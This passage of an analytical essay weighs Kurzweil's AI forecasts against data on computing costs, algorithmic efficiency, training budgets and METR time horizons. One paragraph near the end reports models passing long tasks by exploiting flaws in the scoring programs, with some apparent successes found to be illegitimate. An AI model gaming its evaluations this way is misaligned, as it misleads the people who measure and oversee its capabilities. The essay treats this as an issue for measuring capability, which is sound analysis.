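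Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized this plan in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in MIT's *Technology Review*. They argued that research on a natural system usually gets harder as it goes deeper, because scientists keep finding details that need new theories, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Better scanners would produce more data about the brain, but researchers would still have to understand it, and nothing guaranteed that their understanding would grow exponentially. Allen and Greaves thought human-level AI was possible, but very unlikely by 2045 without breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict.

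Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the finished brain, because the design has to fit in the genome. In 2001 he had estimated that the genome contains about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and that the initial design of the brain takes up only about 100 million. Recording every connection would take thousands of trillions of bytes. So the brain must repeat the same patterns, and researchers need to understand each pattern only once.

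This is a good answer to anyone who thinks researchers must understand every connection separately, but it doesn't show that the patterns are easy to discover. A short set of instructions can produce something very difficult to analyse, and the genome works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry those 100 million bytes don't describe. Kurzweil himself pointed out that experience adds enormously to the brain's complexity after birth.

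So far, brain research has gone more as Allen and Greaves expected. Kurzweil wrote that in the 2020s people would be able to map every neuron and connection in the human brain. In 2024 scientists published such a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. By Kurzweil's count, a human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many.

But Kurzweil also described another route, which worked much better. He expected people to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He predicted that computers would be able to read by the 2010s and that people could then have them read "all of the world's literature". Developers of language models have done something very like this. His remark that a trained machine can share its skills instantly also holds for these models, because anyone with a copy has everything the model learned. Kurzweil was right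 that there would be a source for the software but wrong about the main one, since he considered copying the brain the "most compelling scenario".

Allen and Greaves also deserve some credit. No one used exponential curves for brain scanning or computer prices to predict the Transformer, the network design on which most language models depend. But researchers could not have trained these models without a huge increase in computing power, which Kurzweil emphasized more than almost anyone.

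### How he chose his data

Another objection is that Kurzweil's trends depend on which data he plotted. The 49 machines on his computing chart were, in his words, "famous calculators and computers". Famous machines are often unusually advanced, so they may not be typical of what people could buy.

The trend leaves much room for interpretation, and Kurzweil himself has described it in two ways. In *Turing's Prophecy*, a talk he first gave in June 1995, Kurzweil (2001) said that every calculator and computer since 1890 would form "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart, which would mean a constant doubling time. He gave that time as 18 months. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that he had plotted the 49 machines, found to his surprise that the line curved upwards, and concluded that the doubling time was shrinking.

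His predicted date for a personal computer with the brain's capacity barely changed between the talk and the essay. It was 2020 in the talk, and the essay gives both "around 2020" and "around the year 2023". In 1995 he had arrived at the date differently, by assuming that both the speed and the density of neural-network chips would double every 18 months.

Selection cannot explain the whole computing trend, since other people's data on computer prices also show exponential growth. Selection is a more serious problem for the chart Kurzweil used to argue that all evolution is accelerating. The chart plotted milestones such as the first cells, the first humans, printing and the computer, and showed steadily shrinking gaps between them. Kevin Kelly objected in 2006 that such a chart would make a singularity seem near whenever someone drew it. People remember recent events in more detail than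 ancient ones, so the latest milestones always appear close together.

In his 2005 book Kurzweil had already plotted fifteen lists of milestones by different authors and reference works, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and they showed a similar pattern. This answers the charge that he had picked the milestones himself, but not Kelly's objection, because all fifteen authors were looking back from roughly the same time. Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled such lists, thought the data could equally well fit an S-shaped curve, with change about to slow down.

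### Grading his predictions

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. He graded the first list himself in October 2010. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Adding the first two groups gives

(115 + 12) ÷ 147 = 86%.

According to РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a Russian news article, he still says that his predictions are 86% accurate.

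Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, published an independent assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 in 2013. He divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine people graded statements for him directly, and a separate group did so through Youtopia, a website for volunteers. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and the predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements.

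| Graders | Predictions for | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | Under half | Over half |

The remaining 12% in the first row are the predictions that Kurzweil called partially correct. For 2019, more than half of the volunteers' grades were "false", not counting those that were "weakly false".

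Part of the gap for 2009 comes from how the graders treated lateness. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that had come true a little after the deadline or soon would. But this explains only eight percentage points. He graded 78% of his predictions "entirely correct", nearly twice the share that Armstrong's nine volunteers accepted.

Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what the predictions meant. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, for example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "computers will disappear". Devices in eyeglasses and contact lenses would project images onto people's retinas, and everyone would have very fast wireless internet access at all times. Someone who grades this as a single prediction would probably call it false, but splitting it up could earn partial credit for the wireless access, since many people had smartphones by then. A generous grader could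 even say that computers had begun to disappear into telephones. Kurzweil knew what he had intended and had a reputation to protect, so it isn't surprising that he read his predictions generously.

The volunteers had no such stake, but they weren't a random sample. Armstrong found most of his through *LessWrong*, an online forum whose members tend to be interested in AI. The two groups who graded the predictions for 2009 also differed by 12 percentage points on the share that were true, so both figures are approximate.

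A score of 42% is better than it may sound, since random guessing would not have got half the predictions right and many of them would have seemed strange in 1999. Armstrong thought the 2009 results made Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at judging his own accuracy. The results for 2019 were considerably worse. Kurzweil made those predictions twenty years ahead instead of ten, and a forecaster who expects change to accelerate will predict much bigger changes for the later date.

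The 1995 talk makes further predictions, some of them jokes, in an imaginary history told from 2030. Kurzweil expected a standard personal computer of 2010 to run at 100,000 million instructions per second, which was about right for a fast one. His predictions about how people would use computers were much less accurate. He expected that by 2000 Americans would do most of their reading on screens and would have halved their use of paper, and that telephone companies would offer automatic translation in the early 2000s.

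Kurzweil's most accurate guess was that in 2011 researchers would announce that a program called TIM had passed the Turing test, and that experts would reject the claim because the judge knew too little about AI and had too little time. Something very similar happened with the chatbot Eugene Goostman in 2014.

These grades are of limited use for judging the 2029 date because most of the statements were about devices and how people would use them, not about human-level intelligence. The grades do suggest that Kurzweil tends to expect things too early. "False" means only that a prediction had not come true by its deadline, and some of those predictions have come true since.

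### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

One of Kurzweil's forecasts has an agreed scoring method. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* set the stakes at $20,000 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

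Kapor's main argument was that people learn mostly from experience, and that book learning builds on that experience. Kurzweil expected a machine to get its knowledge of the world by reading. Kapor doubted that a machine without a human body and a human life could answer a persistent judge convincingly. Language models are a direct test of his argument because they learn mostly from text.

Turing left many details of his test open, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published rules to fill them in. A committee of three people chooses three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat on the committee and Kapor or his nominee another, and those two choose the third member. Each judge exchanges typed messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of

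3 × 4 × 2 = 24 hours.

All four candidates may invent a life history. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition is surprisingly demanding. Even a computer so good that the judges ranked the four candidates at random would fail some trials, just as a human would. The rules require at least three trials in each session but do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee may have to decide.

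This test is much harder than the five-minute games in which most interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for a human. Two hours gives a judge time to return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new, or check whether it gets tired. The committee can also choose judges who know the usual weaknesses of language models.

In 2014 neither man accepted that Eugene Goostman's performance had settled the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. People still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test, and *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) traces the different positions.

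Kurzweil's bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put it to forecasters on Metaculus, and by October 2025 the combined forecast of 525 people put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. On a related question about a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges, the site's forecast was May 2029, a few months before the bet's deadline. Even if a machine is good enough in time, Kurzweil could still lose because the computer was unlucky in its ranking or because nobody ran the test, although the rules provide for a final session in 2029.

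### What he has said since 2024

Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news article, reports that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level computers and 2045 for the singularity. The article also quotes him as saying that people will expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes an earlier version of this prediction, with a billionfold increase. The two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, although he may not have been measuring quite the same thing.

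On 7 April 2026, Kurzweil told a conference in San Francisco that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029, but admitted that its definition could be vague. In a Korean newspaper report of the event, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, 이 (2026) adds that Kurzweil is writing a book about the arrival of AGI and plans to publish it in 2029.

Kurzweil has moved one of his other dates back. In 2016 he predicted that from about 2029, medical progress would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. At the 2026 conference he changed the date to 2032 and said that people currently got back about four months for each year they lived. A three-year shift over a decade is small, but it is a reason to doubt that his curves can be used to predict such dates precisely.

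In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be twenty years away. The comparison fits many forecasters but not Kurzweil, whose predicted date of 2029 was thirty years away when he first gave it and is now three years away. In November 2026, he told Fortune in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* that machine intelligence is a way for people to expand who they are and that it will "expand exponentially", but he gave no dates.

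It has become less clear what Kurzweil expects in 2029. In his bet with Kapor, he predicts that a machine will pass a Turing test with written rules. In РИА Новости's account, he predicts a computer that can do absolutely anything a human can, only better and faster. A program that converses convincingly for two hours might win him the bet without being able to repair a car or run a company.

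## How fast computing and algorithms have improved

Kurzweil thought in 2001 that computing per dollar was doubling every year, twice as often as the number of components on a chip under Moore's law. Economists and AI researchers have measured the price of computing, the efficiency of AI algorithms and the amount of computation that developers use. These three inputs to AI have changed at very different speeds.

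### The cost of computing since 1850

The longest series comes from the Yale economist Nordhaus (2007), whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He assigned a speed of 1 to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

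No single test suits all these machines, because the early ones could only add. Nordhaus therefore used several tests in turn:

- For adding machines, he used the time an addition took, and assumed that people multiplied by adding repeatedly.
- For computers from about 1945 to 1975, he used a formula that also took account of memory, the length of the numbers and the time needed to get data in and out.
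- For later computers, he used standard sets of programs, which included chess, file compression and image recognition.

Joining tests like this could let small errors build up over 150 years. To check, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell personal computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct comparison and 410 billion times as fast by Nordhaus's index, a trivial difference relative to the size of the increase.

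Between 1850 and 2006, the computing that a dollar buys rose by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation, or nearly 43 doublings. Almost all of this came after 1944, the year Nordhaus identified as the most likely break in the trend. Before then, progress was so slow that he could not statistically distinguish it from zero. Kurzweil gave a doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950, but that period includes the first electronic computers, which may explain much of the difference from Nordhaus's finding.

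Nordhaus reported logarithmic growth rates, which look smaller than ordinary percentages. For a logarithmic rate r, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ r. His fastest decade was 1985 to 1995, at 74.3% a year, so computing per dollar doubled in

0.693 ÷ 0.743 ≈ 0.93 years.

That is an ordinary growth rate of about 110% a year. The preceding decade was the slowest after the war, with a doubling time of 3.2 years. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

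This record only partly supports Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Computing per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and every 1.1 years afterwards, so improvement did speed up. But the speedup was uneven, since computing costs fell faster in the decade after the war than in any of the next three. Nordhaus had published an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing*, in 2001, so McCarthy's audience could already have checked Kurzweil's hardware claim against independent data.

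### Graphics processors and AI chips

Nordhaus's series ends just before AI researchers began to rely on graphics processors (GPUs). Manufacturers designed these chips to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once, which also suits neural networks.

Early measurements suggested that progress had slowed sharply. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper, compared with four years over the previous quarter century. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that GPUs took 5 to 17 years to do the same, depending on the kind of calculation. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) took new types of chip and cloud computing into account, and found that the cost of computing was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since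 the mid-2010s.

In a 2022 study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI found that computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, looked only at Nvidia's data-centre chips, which most AI companies use. In its latest estimate, Epoch AI weighted each AI chip by spending on it from 2023 to 2025 and found that computing per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%.

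The table converts all these rates to doubling times. Dividing the time for a tenfold improvement by log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 gives the doubling time.

| Source | What a dollar buys | Period | Doubling time (years) | Compared with one and two years |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Nordhaus | Computing in general | 1945–1955 | 1.5 | Between |
| Nordhaus | Computing in general | 1955–1965 | 1.6 | Between |
| Nordhaus | Computing in general | 1965–1975 | 1.9 | About two |
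| Nordhaus | Computing in general | 1975–1985 | 3.2 | Slower |
| Nordhaus | Computing in general | 1985–1995 | 0.9 | About one |
| Nordhaus | Computing in general | 1995–2006 | 1.1 | About one |
| AI Impacts | Computing in general | 25 years before the slowdown | 1.2 | About one |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, 32-bit | To 2017 | 3.0–4.8 | Slower |
| AI Impacts | GPUs, 32-bit | To 2020 | 5.1 | Slower |
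| AI Impacts | GPUs, 16-bit | To 2020 | 3.0 | Slower |
| AI Impacts | GPUs, 16-bit combined multiply and add | To 2020 | 1.5 | Between |
| Epoch AI | All GPUs | To 2021 | 2.5 | Slower |
| Epoch AI | GPUs common in machine learning | To 2021 | 2.1 | About two |
| Epoch AI | Fastest GPUs | To 2021 | 3.0 | Slower |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 | About two |
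| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 | Slower |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | Between |

### Why the price estimates differ

Much of the disagreement among doubling times comes from the number format. Halving the bits (binary digits) in each number usually lets a chip do about twice as many calculations per second. Designers have also added special circuits for the multiplications and additions that neural networks need. The three GPU rows from AI Impacts cover similar chips, yet their doubling times range from 1.5 to 5.1 years.

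"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, puts the doubling time of GPU performance at about one year. Part of that speed comes from comparing older chips' 16-bit results with newer chips' 4-bit results. AI developers do benefit from lower precision, because neural networks work well with imprecise numbers. But Del Sozzo and colleagues object that going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings, and there is little room for more. Epoch AI adjusts for precision in its latest estimate by counting a 4-bit calculation as a quarter of a 16-bit one.

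Scientists whose calculations need 64-bit numbers have gained much less. Nvidia has given these calculations low priority. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar took 14 years to double on chips with few circuits for them.

The fastest Nvidia chip of each year improved more quickly than the typical one, but its price also rose more quickly, by 23% a year compared with 15%. As a result, computing per dollar grew slightly more slowly for the fastest chips. Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. That figure overstates the TPU's advantage, because Epoch AI used what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit.

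Most of these studies use purchase prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), based on Epoch AI's figures, leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, while Nordhaus included operating costs. AI Impacts found that renting computing in the cloud cost around a hundred times as much as other computing in 2015. If that ratio stayed constant, the doubling time would be the same for renting and buying, because both prices would fall at the same rate.

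Pricing a whole computer instead of its computing power makes a larger difference. The US government's index for personal computers implies a doubling time of 2.4 years for 1990 to 2004. Nordhaus found 1.2 years for roughly the same period. He pointed out that a Dell computer sold for $809 in 2005 contained a processor that cost $218. Disk drives, the case and assembly probably did not get cheaper as fast as computing did.

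Finally, estimates from short periods can vary widely with the dates chosen. In Epoch AI's latest data, computing per dollar grew at only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, a doubling time of 12 years. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The average doubling time of 1.7 years depends heavily on that switch, but a comparison over a longer period gives a similar figure. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

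### The same result with less computation

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation it took to reach the same level of performance in different years. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of a well-known 2012 network as the standard. By 2019, training a network to that accuracy took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

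Before the rise of large neural networks, researchers mostly measured algorithmic progress on other problems. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covered logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In chess, for example, faster computers seemed to account for about half of the improvement over four decades.

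Rates of improvement varied widely between problems. Some programs for complicated optimization problems, such as scheduling, roughly doubled in speed every year. In competitions to solve logic problems, programs improved by only 5% to 15% a year, a doubling time of 5 to 14 years.

Grace thought the competitions were better evidence than studies that looked back at successful problems. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a bolder claim, made in 2010 by scientists advising the US president, that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. One of their examples was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. The figures may well be right for that problem, but an example chosen because it improved enormously is weak evidence of typical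 improvement.

Her report is now mainly of historical interest, because it came out just as neural networks were starting to improve rapidly. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, collects later estimates, including a quite uncertain one from 2022 that centres on nine months and one from 2024 of about eight months for language models.

The latest estimate is faster still. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that

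C = k ln F + b,

where C is the capability score, F is the computation used in training, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The number k measures how much extra capability comes from extra computation alone. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way.

With k at 0.168, they could work out b for each leading model, and it rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from computation alone would take

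e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much computing every year. So on this estimate, the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, halving roughly every five months.

The main weakness is k, which rests on three families of four models each:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in computation needed | 95% range | Halving time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2–10 | 5 months |
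| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1–10 | 6 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7–50 | 3 months |

If extra computation adds little capability, better algorithms must account for more of the progress. This is why the lower k for Llama 3.1 leads to a much higher estimate. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean algorithms are not improving, to 50, which would mean the computation needed halves every two months. The earlier studies make the low end hard to believe, but they cannot confirm the sixfold figure.

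Algorithms may not improve at a single rate, because some new methods save little computation in small models and a great deal in large ones. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, so they assumed that the savings were the same at every size. If that assumption is wrong, some of the apparent progress in algorithms depends on developers being able to afford larger models.

### Cheaper computing and larger budgets

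The computation used to train AI systems has grown much faster than falling prices can explain. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that the amount used for leading systems had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled about every five months.

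If the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, the rest of that growth is

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

times a year. Developers achieved most of this by buying or renting more chips and using them for longer. They may also have kept the chips busier, which costs nothing extra, so 3.4 slightly overstates the growth in spending. In terms of doublings, cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of the total.

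Sales of AI chips show a similar division. According to figures from Epoch AI, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the chips it tracks in the first quarter of 2023 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending therefore grew 16-fold, while the computing that each dollar bought grew 2.5-fold. Together they give

16 × 2.5 = 40

times as much new computing power per quarter. Spending contributed four doublings and better value only 1.3.

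Kurzweil's chart of how much computing $1,000 buys leaves out how much people will spend. Anyone who had used it in 2012 to predict the size of future training runs would therefore have guessed far too low, even with his optimistic one-year doubling time.

Budgets are also a less dependable source of growth than prices, which can keep falling for decades without anyone having to spend more. If spending on the largest training run rose 3.4-fold every year, a project that cost $1 billion would cost around $1.5 trillion six years later. Very few organisations could pay that, so the growth of training computation will have to slow unless chips start to improve much faster.

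### Which inputs double every two years

The price of AI computing has halved about every two years over the past two decades. Estimates of the halving time for Nvidia's data-centre chips, for GPUs common in machine learning and for recent purchases of AI chips range from 1.7 to 2.5 years.

Training computation has grown far faster, and algorithms have probably improved faster too, although the latest estimate for algorithms is very uncertain. If computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms make it six times as effective each year, the combined input grows 30-fold a year, doubling about every two and a half months. Across the full range of the estimate for algorithms, combined growth could be from fivefold to 250-fold a year.

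Memory has improved much more slowly. A neural network constantly moves numbers between a chip's memory and its processor, so a fast processor may have to wait. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the transfer speed a dollar buys rose by at most 8% a year, a rate that doubles it in about nine years. Almost all the GPU figures are for a processor that never waits, so they probably overstate how much cheaper useful work has become.

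Kurzweil's doubling time of one year was about right for computing in general when he wrote his essay, since Nordhaus found 1.1 years for 1995 to 2006. But Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, to about 11 months by 2023. The actual doubling time for AI chips was closer to 20 months.

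## Whether AI performance itself doubles

McCarthy's "No" was about the output of AI, which can double only on a ratio scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is no more a ratio scale than chess ratings are. Epoch AI calculates it using the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

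where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Only the difference between C and D matters, so Epoch AI had to choose a zero point. It gave 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. On this scale GPT-4 has about 126 points and GPT-6 Astra 167, which is a third more. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every capability and difficulty, its predictions would stay the same, but Astra would have 67 points to GPT-4's 26, more than two and a half times as many. Neither ratio means anything.

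Error rates are measured on a ratio scale and can keep halving. Raising a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% halves its errors, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%, but few people would call these equal amounts of progress.

### Ratings and computation in chess

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a designer of the chess machine Belle, matched versions of it that searched to different depths against each other. Each extra half-move of search took around five or six times as much computation and added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. That is about 80 points per doubling of computation. Common estimates for later programs are 50 to 70.

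A chess player rated d points above an opponent should score 10^(d/400) game points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point each. The table shows the expected results when an improved program plays its original version, assuming each doubling of computation adds 60 rating points.

| Computation | Rating gain | Expected score | Points won per point lost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
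| 1× | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2× | 60 | 59% | 1.4 |
| 4× | 120 | 67% | 2 |
| 16× | 240 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,024× | 600 | 97% | 32 |

As computation grows exponentially, the rating rises in a straight line, the expected score flattens out, and the last column, which is a ratio scale, doubles with every two doublings of computation. When McCarthy gave his lecture, the computing a dollar bought was doubling roughly every year, so on this scale hardware alone would have doubled the performance of chess programs about every two years, the rate McCarthy rejected. A chess player using ratings could just as correctly have described the same progress as a steady gain of 60 points a year.

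Neither describes AI in general. Hans Moravec's essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* estimates that Deep Blue was as powerful as an ordinary computer running 3 trillion instructions per second. This was a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain, yet it was enough to beat the world champion at chess. A general measure needs many kinds of task and a unit that applies to all of them.

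### How a time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit. The method, from its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, has four steps:

1. METR collects software tasks that a computer can usually score. The shortest take people a few seconds. One of the longest asks for a much faster version of a program that analyses financial trades, which takes a specialist about eight hours.
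2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long.
3. An AI system attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task.

One way to write the curve is

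P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the "50% time horizon".

If h is four hours and b is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can safely hand over any four-hour job. It also doesn't mean that the system works for four hours, since it may finish or fail within minutes.

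Horizons are lengths of time, so they can double. The newsletter Understanding AI compares GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do tasks of about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks of about three hours, and calls GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder". That figure is the ratio of the tasks' lengths, and their difficulty may not have grown by the same factor.

### How quickly horizons have doubled

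METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and recalculated the trend. The doubling times in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last column shows how much growth the newer ones would produce in a year.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
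| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Even the slowest of these is more than three times as fast as doubling every two years. But forecasts depend heavily on the trend's starting date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR put its horizon at 320 minutes. If the trend since 2019 continued from there, the horizon would reach about 70 hours two years later, or less than two working weeks. The trend since 2024 would give about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

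METR corrected its estimates on 3 March 2026, lowering the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 to 12.0 hours. The doubling time since 2023 hardly changed, at 129 days.

Even a horizon of 12 hours surprised people who knew the data well. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she noted that Opus 4.6 had gone from about five hours to 12 in two and a half months, though she did not take the exact figure literally.

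Estimates of long horizons warrant caution. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The new set has 31 longer tasks, but people completed and timed only five, and METR estimated the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above that length are unreliable.

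The 80% horizon is shorter (about four hours for Mythos Preview), so it stays within the range of well-tested tasks for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that 80% horizons on METR's tasks were doubling every 4.2 months. In December 2025 it reported that the length of its own computer-security tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and the models of spring 2026 did better than its earlier trend implied. Progress on computer-security tasks has therefore also been exponential, though the institute's two reports give different doubling times, much as METR's three starting dates do.

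### Whether the trend depends on the tasks

METR's choice of tasks greatly affects the level of the horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses unusual machine-learning problems and gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, four times METR's figure. Language models estimated how long the tasks would take humans, which is a serious weakness. Although the levels differ, both horizons doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

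This is less surprising than it looks. If an error makes every horizon too long by the same factor, k, then

k × h(0) × 2^(t/T)

still doubles in the time T. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several possible errors in the human times. One of them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR ignores, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every test. The remaining danger is an error that grows with the length of the task. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, for example, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the true trend would be steeper.

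Cheating by the models could bias the trend the other way. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. According to Metavert, at least 16% of apparent successes on long tasks were illegitimate. METR has removed or repaired tasks that were easy to cheat on, and it can count the cheating it finds as failure. Undetected cheating would inflate the measured level of performance, and it would also inflate the growth if newer models cheat more. That is plausible, because only newer models score well on the long tasks.

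In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) challenges METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption, refitted the data for 26 models, and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

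This may explain part of the apparent speedup. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Between those dates, models crossed the easy stretch, so a trend line starting in 2023 or 2024 includes a period when horizons were bound to rise quickly. However, horizons have kept doubling since then on tasks of several hours, where Fithian found that METR's assumption holds fairly well.

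Another explanation is that developers found a better training method. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers could increase the computation for this training very quickly because they had been using little. Once it takes a large share of their spending, it can grow only as fast as their total budgets, so the post predicts a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027.

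### Results from real research

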